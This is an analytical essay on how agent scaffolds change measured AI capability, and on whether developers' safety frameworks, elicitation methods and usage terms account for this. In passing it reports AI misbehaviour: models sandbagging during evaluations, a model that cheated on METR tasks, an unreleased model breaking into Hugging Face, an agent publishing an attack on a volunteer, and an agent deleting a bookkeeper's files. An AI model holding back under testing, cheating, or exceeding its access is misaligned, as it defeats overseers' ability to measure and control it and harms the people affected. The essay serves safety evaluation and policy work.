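On the easier questions, the three Claude models followed the prediction, with the strongest varying least. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7 had the widest gap, answering 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with a rater. A statistical test across all five models confirmed that the scaffold mattered more for some than for others, but not in the direction Starace predicted.

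There is reason to doubt the 28 points because the scaffolds' tools differed. ReAct had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two structured scaffolds, which shared the same tools, have almost the same advantage for Opus, so nearly all of the gap lies in the comparisons where the tools also differed. The search tool used each company's own search service where one was available, which might help explain why the Claude models gained more than GPT-5.5.

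Another problem is that some attempts failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read. This mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Counting these attempts as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out seems fairer, but it could exaggerate the gap if questions that required fetching a web page were harder than average.

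To save money, Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, although the registered plan had it on. Hu and colleagues did the same. Gai and colleagues argue that a model that reasons at length may do some of a scaffold's work itself. If so, the Starace and Hu studies may overstate how much scaffolds add to models as people normally use them.

The study is still useful evidence against a general rule that stronger models need less scaffolding. Even at 14 points, Opus varied more than Sonnet, which varied by 10 on the same count. The study is much weaker evidence that the gain grows with ability.

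### Wide gaps on other work

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 office tasks that mix several languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Each model worked in four agent scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code and 69.8 in Codex. The score of GLM-5.1, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, varied by less than one point across all four.

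The same results include two pairs of successive models, and in both pairs the newer model varied more. The gap rose from 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 22.5 for Opus 4.8, and from 0.9 for GLM-5.1 to 6.4 for GLM-5.2. Each score is the best of up to three runs, so small differences mean little, but these figures do not show a decline.

The gaps between scaffolds are also wide on the hard command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4. In the six-scaffold comparison by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 19 of 63 tasks (30%) in PI and 36 (57%) in OpenHands. They ran each combination only once, but a difference of 17 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

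A wide gap between scaffolds does not necessarily mean that outsiders can improve on the developer's result. Opus 4.8 did best in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and scored 14.5 points lower in OpenClaw. Comparing the developer's own scaffold with the best alternative is a better test of whether outsiders add anything. The two studies allow twelve such comparisons.

| Model | Type of task | Developer's own scaffold | Best alternative | Difference (points) |
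|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multilingual office work | 79.7 | 80.0 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual office work | 92.3 | 80.5 | −11.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Multilingual office work | 80.8 | 83.7 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General terminal use | 68.9 | 65.4 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Professional workflows | 54.3 | 53.1 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hard command-line tasks | 49.2 | 57.1 | +7.9 |
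| GPT-6 Astra | General terminal use | 63.7 | 66.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Professional workflows | 56.3 | 58.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hard command-line tasks | 55.6 | 60.3 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General terminal use | 51.9 | 62.6 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Professional workflows | 40.9 | 51.2 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hard command-line tasks | 9.5 | 7.9 | −1.6 |

The best alternative won eight of the twelve comparisons. Its lead was never more than 8 points for the Claude and GPT models, but it exceeded 10 points twice for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers ran in a pre-release version of DeepSeek Harness. These leads are probably slightly too high, since the best of three or four alternatives may be ahead partly by luck, and the 7.9-point lead is a difference of only five tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have come fairly close to the best result in these studies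 by testing thoroughly in their own products, while DeepSeek could have missed about 10 points on some kinds of work. A developer that tested only in a single basic loop could miss a lot more. If Anthropic had tested Opus 5 only in PI, it would have seen about half of what the model could do on the hard command-line tasks.

### Why the studies disagree

The gain depends a good deal on the type of task. Hu and colleagues also tested their models on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The two newest models gained much more from OpenCode on ProgramBench than on bug fixing.

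| Model | OpenCode's lead on bug fixing (points) | OpenCode's lead on whole programs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.3 |

The weaker models did not consistently benefit from OpenCode on ProgramBench, so the gain there seemed to grow with model ability. A typical bug fix touches a few functions and follows a familiar routine, and developers may have trained their models heavily on such tasks. Rebuilding a whole program can take tens of thousands of lines, and the agent has to run the original to work out what it does.

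The minimal loop often handled that badly. In one task, the model ran the original program 133 times without covering its main features, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. Hu and colleagues built a scaffold with better tools and specialised sub-agents, in which the model ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the model made only three such checks before writing the program when it used the minimal loop, compared with 45 when it used the scaffold.

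Saturation also explains some of the disagreement, because a scaffold can't add much when a model already solves nearly everything. Suppose a scaffold always lets a model solve a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise fail. It would raise one model's score from 50% to 60% but a stronger model's only from 95% to 96%, even though it works equally well for both. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in Dan and colleagues' benchmark, leaving only four for a better scaffold to help with, while its score on Terminal-Bench 4 had plenty of room to vary.

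Measuring the share of failures that a scaffold eliminates partly corrects for this. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread fell from 15.6 points to 4.4, but only from 20% to 16% as a share of the worst scaffold's failures, and the second range mixes two models. OpenHands' lead on the Claude Sonnet models shrinks more clearly by this measure. It cut the minimal loop's failures by 29% with the older model and 16% with the newer one, so some of that decline is probably real.

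Very weak models can distort the trend in the opposite direction. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five scaffolds, including one of their own, on models small enough to run on a home graphics card. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the models could reliably produce. The other scaffolds improved with model size while this one did not, so the gap between scaffolds appeared to grow. Perfect scores on some tasks made the gap appear to shrink for the largest models, and one model from a different family made it appear to peak at middle sizes. Wang and Huang concluded that their four model sizes could not settle the question.

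Some models may also have adapted to a particular scaffold during training. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on records from one scaffold can lose up to 29 points when moved to another. This would explain why Opus 4.8 did so much better in Claude Code than in Codex. But it cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in OpenAI's own Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 was only slightly better in Claude Code than elsewhere. Where training does cause the gap, the developer has tied the model's best performance to its own product, which puts third-party scaffold builders at a disadvantage.

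Finally, a scaffold can change the tokens and money a model uses much more than its success rate. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In the six-scaffold comparison, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the hard command-line tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

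Cost also limits what an agent can accomplish for an operator on a limited budget. Someone with $20 to spend on a task could make one attempt in DeepSeek Harness or four in PI. Two scaffolds with equal leaderboard scores can therefore produce quite different agents in practice, and a maintainer who cuts the cost of a successful run to a tenth has contributed something important even if the score doesn't change.

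### What would settle the trend

Most of these studies compare models of roughly the same age, so they measure the gain at one moment. A proper test would take the comparison proposed for measuring the size of the gain and repeat it on four or five successive models from each of several developers, using the same tasks each time and with reasoning switched on. The tasks would need to include open-ended work and be hard enough that the newest model still fails about half of them. Testers would report the gain in points, the share of failures that scaffolding turns into successes, and the cost.

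The test would also have to be large. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference between two scaffolds 80% of the time, while 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A change in the gain is harder to detect because both measurements are uncertain. Showing that a gain had fallen from 10 points to 5 would take about 900 tasks, roughly twice as many, if the noise were similar. Repeated runs would reduce that number.

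Testers could also check the critics' claim about hidden ability by putting old models into new scaffolds. If an early-2025 model in the best late-2026 scaffold performed almost as well as a late-2026 model, its developer's original tests had missed much of its ability. If the scaffold raised its score by only a few points, most of the progress since then came from training.

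## Whether developers' safety tests allow for scaffolds

The largest AI developers each publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Google both commit to using scaffolds in these tests, while Anthropic makes no specific commitment about them in its current framework. None of the three sets a numerical safety margin for better scaffolds that outsiders may write later, or commits to retesting a model whenever someone publishes one.

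### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit commitment. OpenAI tries to measure everything that the attackers it worries about could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings and in the "best presently-available scaffolds". It treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving.

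OpenAI's commitment to test again is looser. It watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed". Its examples of deployments the framework covers include a new frontier model, a much more capable agent, and a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. A better scaffold that a volunteer publishes for an unchanged API fits none of these examples, although the list is not exhaustive.

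OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the existing framework and confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". One of the framework's two tests for this threshold also refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a developer could not rule out that a model meets it by testing the model without tools.

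Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more cautious about scaffolds but gives more detail on safety margins. Google seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding" and enough computing power to assess the systems that people are likely to build with its model. It sets an alert threshold below each danger level so that a test gives warning before a model reaches that level, and it calls the gap a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

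Google gives no size for the buffer. When a model sets off an alert but Google judges it still far from the danger level, Google may respond by updating the alert threshold. That could be a sensible correction to an oversensitive test, but it also means that the buffer depends on the judgement of the company that wants to release the model. Google concedes that other people may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, and that its tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google does.

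According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 version mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, explaining that specific methods went out of date and that nobody could yet say precisely how large a buffer should be. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, from July, has neither the figures nor the general requirement. Anthropic instead promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous, and a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models.

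| Developer | Scaffolds used in tests | Allowance for better elicitation | Testing after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The best available at the time | Treats each result as a lower bound; no figure | Reassesses tests "as needed" |
| Google | "Appropriate" ones, for systems people are likely to build | Alert thresholds and a safety buffer; no figure | Monitors after release; a formal reassessment depends on changes to the model |
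| Anthropic | No specific commitment | No specific commitment | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's schedule is the only one of the three with a fixed interval, which is an advantage when scaffolds change every few days. But a Risk Report is an analysis, and Anthropic could write one without running an old model in a new scaffold. OpenAI sets a demanding standard for the first test but no date for the next one.

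The frameworks also allow vague reporting. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, and Anthropic promises to document its evaluations and their results. Neither promise mentions the name of the scaffold, the token budget or the number of attempts, which an outsider would need to tell whether a better scaffold had raised the model's performance above what the test measured.

### How testers look for a model's limit

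In March 2024, METR published an example set of elicitation guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without testers having to do all of that work first. The testers give the model basic training in using tools, put it in the best scaffold they have, and improve the agent on a set of practice tasks. They then run it on a separate set of test tasks and read the records of the failed runs.

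METR divides the failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. Testers fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to reduce these on the practice tasks but leave any that remain in the final score.
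- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix that might do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers may correct these in the final score or try to solve them in practice.

The method should catch most of what a quick change of scaffold would add. It is less likely to catch what a dedicated maintainer would add, because METR counts some failures as real when the ideal tool would take a lot of labour to build, and somebody may later build it.

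METR therefore asks the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the result. Neither OpenAI's and Google's testing procedures nor Anthropic's policy requires that second attempt. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

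AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives researchers a checklist for setting a proper baseline, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures and reporting both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. It also relates the elicitation effort to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. A scaffold that only a specialist can operate matters less in a test of what amateurs could do, unless someone packages it so that amateurs can install it. Such packaging is much of what a popular third-party scaffold provides.

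AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If Anthropic's old sixfold buffer is read as a multiple of training compute, it would have covered only the bottom of that range.

#### Attackers and surprises

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two reasons a safety test can underestimate a model. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its users. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by deliberately scaffolding or retraining it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might perform if something in real use triggers behaviour that the test did not.

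Third-party scaffolds are relevant to both. A criminal might write one to make a model better at hacking. The bookkeeper was not trying to extract anything, but the scaffold still put the model in a situation its developer may never have tested.

To assess the risk from criminals, a developer can compare its testers with the likely attackers. Redwood gives the example of a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined and be more skilled. If that team cannot get a dangerous result with the scaffolds available at the time, the lone attackers probably cannot either. The comparison would be much less reassuring if the attacker were a government.

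The second problem, which a large red team does little to solve, is that the model might hold back during a test and then do better in use. Researchers call this sandbagging. Developers can train a model on dangerous tasks to bring out its full ability, but Redwood points out that the training may miss the task that matters. If a developer has ten such tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, a model that holds back on only one of the test tasks would never have been trained on that task. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

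### A test with its settings published

In late 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own scaffold, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR disclosed the scaffolds, the budget and most of the assumptions.

METR then looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Allowing more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. The model did significantly worse in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in METR's, with a horizon under an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. If METR had tested only in Codex, its estimate would have been less than half as long.

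To judge the danger from models that OpenAI might build over the next six months, METR extended the past trend and took a deliberately high estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes, almost five times the measured value. It considered anything below 20 hours too low for the catastrophes it was assessing. The margin between the measured value and the estimate covers later models rather than later scaffolds, but a developer could build a margin for scaffolds in the same way, from the gains that past models made after release.

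METR still relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and did not verify this independently. An evaluator in this position has to trust the developer about any scaffolds it hasn't seen. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published account.

Developers can misjudge even the agents they run themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI controlled the model, the scaffold and the computers in that case, whereas with a third-party scaffold it would have controlled only the model.

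### The evidence from hacking tests

Most measurements of scaffolds use ordinary coding or office tasks. Hacking tests come closer to measuring the abilities that safety frameworks are meant to detect, and AISI has published some of the most useful results.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of expert work. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend by a wide margin.

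AISI deliberately gets these figures with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it states that both lower the results. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens is reasonable for comparing models, since it applies to all of them. But it would be a serious mistake to use the same figures as evidence that a model is safe to connect to any scaffold, because an attacker has no reason to stop at that limit.

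AISI also runs longer tests on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which the agent has to carry out many steps in sequence. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in these tests, 40 times as many as in the shorter ones, and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. Newer models gained the most from the extra tokens. A late version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, while GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

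The number of attempts also matters. A 30% success rate would fall below a 50% danger threshold, but an attacker who could make five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time, unless a failed attempt alerted the victim. A developer has to decide whether its threshold applies to a single attempt or to a series of them.

These scores may also overstate what a model could do against a company with a competent security team, because the simulated networks are small and undefended and the agent starts with access already granted. AISI blames its low figures on the simple scaffold and the token limit together, and gives no separate number for the scaffold. There is good evidence that a basic test understates hacking ability, but a developer can't tell from it how many points to add for somebody else's scaffold.

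Tools matter in other dangerous fields too. In its 2025 trends report, AISI credited tool use with considerable progress toward automating some of the computer work that precedes biology experiments. When given general instructions, agents with web search and specialist software could find the material they needed, though they still struggled to complete a whole design. A test without those tools would have provided little evidence about either result.

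### How large a safety margin should be

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The model it is testing solves 38 in the developer's scaffold. Someone else may write a better scaffold, so the developer looks for a published gap in scores between scaffolds to use as its safety margin.

The developer could estimate the gain from a better scaffold using GPT-6 Astra's results on the hard command-line tasks described earlier, where the best outside scaffold beat OpenAI's own by about 5 points. Adding 5 points to the model's measured 38% gives 43%, which is below the threshold, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. If the developer instead used Claude Opus 4.7's results on the harder GAIA questions, where the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points, the same model's 38% would become 66%, well over the threshold.

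How to add the gap is also debatable. Opus rose from 56% to 84% with the better scaffold, which turned about 64% of its failures into successes. If a new scaffold turned the same share of this model's 62 failures into successes, the score would rise to about 77%.

| Source of the allowance | Added as points | Applied as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 55.6% to 60.3% | 43% | 45% |
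| Claude Opus 4.7, 56% to 84% | 66% | 77% |

Neither benchmark is a good guide to this model. The 28-point gap partly reflects differences in the tools, and a competent developer would not have tested in the worst scaffold. The 5-point gap comes from a more suitable comparison, but that comparison covers only one model on 63 tasks.

METR warned earlier that developers may have left more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. Persistence over many steps also helps in hacking a network, so memory and a large budget might help more there than on a short bug fix.

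The two outside tests described above show that a gap measured on one kind of task can be a poor guide to another. Agents improved little after 5 million tokens on METR's software tasks, but were probably still improving at 100 million on AISI's cyber ranges. A developer that used METR's curve to set its token budget for hacking tests would have stopped far too early, although the token counts are only roughly comparable because the models and scaffolds were different.

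A score of 38 out of 100 also has a standard error of about 5 points from sampling, because √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.049. A 5-point margin is about as large as that error, so it leaves almost no room for gains from a better scaffold.

In this example, the developer needs good evidence that no scaffold likely to appear will add 12 points. It might be able to show this for ordinary coding tasks with a strong recent model. But the published evidence doesn't support that claim for hacking, so the careful course would be to add the safeguards at 38%.

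### Who tests the model and scaffold together

An operator may be the first person to run a particular model, scaffold and set of permissions together. Google comes closest to accepting the job of testing such combinations when it undertakes to assess the systems that people will probably build with its model. OpenAI's promise to use the best available scaffolds would also cover an outside project if it were the best. But the best scaffold for hacking is probably not the most widely used one. A test of maximum ability would miss a popular assistant that adds nothing to a model's score, even though the assistant could be dangerous because of how many people use it and what it is permitted to do by default.

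Maintainers know their own software best, but they are poorly placed to test it for dangerous abilities. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so a volunteer project cannot run them. OpenClaw also changes too quickly for a full evaluation of every release. Maintainers can more realistically test each release for ordinary hazards, such as deleting files without asking or continuing after being told to stop.

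Outside evaluators could run some of the missing tests. AISI has compared the best third-party scaffolds with a simple loop on ordinary software bugs, and the same comparison on its hacking tasks would be very useful. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a new arrangement in which METR and three other organisations examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These evaluators have the access needed to test popular scaffolds on dangerous tasks, and could do so if they and OpenAI agreed.

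OpenAI has also proposed a division of duties in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, which asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This is close to the view that each party should answer for what it could easily prevent. The approach works well for an unlocked server or a stolen key, but less well for an ability that appears only when one party's model runs in another party's scaffold, since each party could secure its own system without either of them testing the two together.

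### The reply that nobody can test every future scaffold

Developers can fairly answer that possible scaffolds are unlimited, and that the best one for a model may appear a year after the model's release. Redwood Research agrees with the basic point. A developer can assemble a red team stronger than a few criminals, but probably not one that can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

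Redwood's answer is to forecast improvements and keep testing. A developer can treat conditions as fixed for each period, test the model with the scaffolds that exist, and test it again when those improve. An attacker who relies on published scaffolds then has no advantage over the red team, which can download the same ones. The plan depends on the model staying on the developer's computers, where the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it, so it works less well for models that anyone can download than for hosted ones.

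Retesting would also be fairly cheap, at least for moderate tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost between $4.66 and $19.94 per hard command-line task in the two scaffolds whose costs appeared earlier. At those prices, running 100 tasks ten times each in five popular scaffolds would cost between $23,300 and $99,700. Repeating this every three months would cost at most about $400,000 a year for each model, excluding pay for staff to read the results. Tasks that need 100 million tokens would cost far more, so a developer might run those only when the cheaper tests showed a jump in performance.

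The reply therefore holds for a developer that failed to foresee an original scaffold, but only until the developer has had time to notice the scaffold and test it. It is a poor reason to ignore scaffolds that were already popular on release day, or to rely on an old result months after a better scaffold became public. AISI suggests that outside agents' shrinking lead on software bugs might partly reflect the time people need to build scaffolds for new models. If so, a test on release day would miss gains that arrive a few months later.

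### What would settle the matter

The most informative experiment would be the second attempt that METR recommended in 2024. Before releasing a model, a developer would record the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks, together with the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and safety margin. Six months later, an independent team with access to the same private tasks would try to beat that score, using any scaffold then available and a budget a serious attacker could afford. The team would publish the difference between the two scores, even if it had to keep the tasks secret.

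One such contest would give evidence about only one model, but twenty would begin to show how large a margin should be. If the outside team gained 12 points or less in 19 of them, a developer like the one in the worked example would have some basis for its decision, although 20 cases are too few to learn much about rare, very large gains. If the gains often exceeded 12 points, a measured 38% would be too close to the threshold for release without the stronger safeguards.

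The contests should include at least one ordinary, widely installed scaffold alongside the most powerful ones. Evaluators could then tell whether dangerous gains require a specialist or come with software millions of people already use. They should also increase the token budget in steps until the score stops rising, because a score still rising when the tokens run out understates the model's limit.

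## What usage policies and API terms say

Developers' contracts make the operator responsible for most of what an agent does and place very little responsibility on the scaffold's maintainer, who may have no contract with the developer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires anyone to report that a scaffold has made a model more capable.

A usage policy lists what people may and may not do with a model. The API terms cover payment, access and losses, and make the usage policy part of the contract. Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's API terms to June 2025 (*Anthropic Commercial Terms*) and OpenAI's to January 2026 (*OpenAI Business Terms*).

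### Who has to follow the rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including API customers, people who use its Claude models through a cloud provider, and the end users of other companies' products built on Claude.

It is less clear whether the policy legally binds those end users. A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, and someone using a travel company's chat window has probably agreed to that company's terms and never seen Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API, do not require customers to get their end users to agree to the policy.

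In practice, Anthropic can hold its customers responsible for what their users do. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required a customer to make "reasonable efforts" to keep its end users within the rules. The current terms drop that phrase and allow the customer and its users to use the service only if they comply. Under either version, Anthropic can suspend a customer if one of its users breaks the rules, however hard the customer tried to prevent it.

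The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement similarly makes customers responsible for everything people do through their applications, and forbids them to let end users break OpenAI's policies. If an end user with an account breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that account, and can suspend it itself if the customer is slow.

It is less clear how the policy applies to maintainers. A volunteer who publishes a scaffold submits nothing to Anthropic when a stranger runs it. But most maintainers use a hosted model to test their software, and many probably have one write some of the code, so they are Anthropic's "users" for that purpose. The policy makes users responsible for "agents they build or deploy", and someone could read "build" as covering every copy of a published scaffold.

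That reading seems unlikely to succeed. A maintainer builds only part of an agent, and the API terms make customers responsible for activity under their own accounts, not other people's. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording against whoever wrote the contract, but Anthropic tries to prevent this in its terms by treating neither side as the drafter.

Bans on building competing products could cause maintainers more trouble. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, this could cover an outsider who uses Claude to write a coding scaffold that competes with Claude Code, although the same terms allow customers to build products on Claude. The ban in OpenAI's 2025 agreement is narrower and covers only competing AI models. xAI's enterprise terms expressly allow customers to combine its models with their own products and offer the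 result to end users.

### What the policies require of agents

Anthropic announced changes on "cybersecurity and agentic use" in its *Usage policy update* (2025). Its separate guidelines, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, give examples of forbidden uses, such as tracking people without their consent, building fake websites, manipulating online polls and installing malware. These are mostly things an operator would do on purpose. The guidelines do not require an operator to limit an agent's permissions, keep a log or confirm deletions.

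The November 2026 policy is broader. It requires users to ensure that their agents comply with it, including in what the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic forbids using its products to bully or harass people. If the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, had run on Claude, its operator could have been in breach even without asking for the post.

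#### Advice, decisions and machines

Anthropic has stricter rules for eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change a model's recommendation must review it before it reaches someone as advice or becomes a decision about them. The affected individual must also know that AI was involved. The rule has exceptions, so an insurer's agent can, for example, pay a claim in full without review because that decision is wholly favourable to the customer.

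The qualified person remains responsible for the accuracy of what the company delivers or decides. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) assigned that responsibility to the business. The change could be unfair to an employee who has to approve an agent's work but had no say in choosing the scaffold. The change doesn't by itself make the employee liable to a victim, because a usage policy only sets rules between a developer and its users.

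Other rules apply when an agent can operate dangerous equipment without a person approving its actions. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must also enforce any limits on things like speed, force and temperature, so telling the model in a prompt to move a robot arm slowly would not be enough.

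The bookkeeper's laptop had no such controls. Anthropic's rules for machines cover only hardware. If they also covered important files, an operator would have needed a scaffold with a working stop command. Deleting duplicate files is also not one of the eleven high-risk areas, so the bookkeeper probably complied with Anthropic's usage policy throughout.

OpenAI uses a looser test. It forbids automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Actions include transactions and submissions, and sensitive areas include "financial activities", so the rule might have covered the deletion of three years of a dentist's invoices. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review or what qualifications they need.

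OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) has a section on agentic features such as "dots", under which the user decides what access and authority to give an agent, is responsible for its actions, and must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. This section seems to describe OpenAI's own features, so it may not apply to a third-party scaffold. But the API contract makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, which leads to much the same result.

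#### How a scaffold may connect

Some rules govern how a scaffold connects to the model. Anthropic forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is making them, the practice behind the January 2026 dispute. Its *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code users tells outside developers to use API keys and bars them from offering a Claude login in their own applications. An operator may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with a personal subscription, even on another company's platform.

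Google has a similar ban for its coding tool Antigravity, and its terms give using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as an example. The limits of the ban are unclear. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI ...*, a programmer asked whether an extension could launch Google's official program without touching the user's login. One user replied that this was fine and that Google really objected to outsiders using a subscription that costs 60% to 90% less than its cloud prices. Another asked for an answer from Google, because users risked penalties on their own accounts, but the thread contains no official reply.

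OpenAI is more permissive about logins. Its "Sign in with ChatGPT" service lets users connect their accounts, including some features, to outside software. Since November 2026, however, a company has needed prior approval to give others direct access to OpenAI's models. Using the models to power an application's features does not by itself require approval, so most scaffolds are exempt.

These connection rules do little to make agents safer. A scaffold that switches from a subscription to an API key keeps the same tools and permissions, though its operator may pay more.

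### Who pays

Three kinds of clause divide losses between a developer and its customer. A warranty disclaimer means the developer does not promise that the product will work. A liability cap limits how much the customer can recover from the developer. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI (policy of November 2026, services agreement of May 2025) |
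|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Everyone who submits inputs, including end users | The customer, which must not let end users break the rules |
| What oversight must there be? | Qualified review of high-risk advice and decisions; human control and independent limits for dangerous equipment | Human review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas |
| What does the developer promise about quality? | Almost nothing; the service comes "as is" | That the service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
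| How much can the customer recover? | At most the previous 12 months' fees | At most the previous 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Which outsiders' claims must the customer cover? | Those related to its inputs or to forbidden uses | Those related to its application, its content or forbidden uses |
| What are the sanctions? | Warnings, slower service, suspension, termination | Limits on access, suspension, termination |

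ConductAtlas quotes the January 2026 version of OpenAI's contract, which has the same exclusion of indirect losses as the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas's summary also mentions the same 12-month cap. Both companies exempt indemnities from their caps.

If the bookkeeper had been paying Anthropic $40 a month for the API, the most they could recover under the contract would be $480. Even that is doubtful, because Anthropic excludes indirect losses and specifically mentions lost data. For a beta feature, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower.

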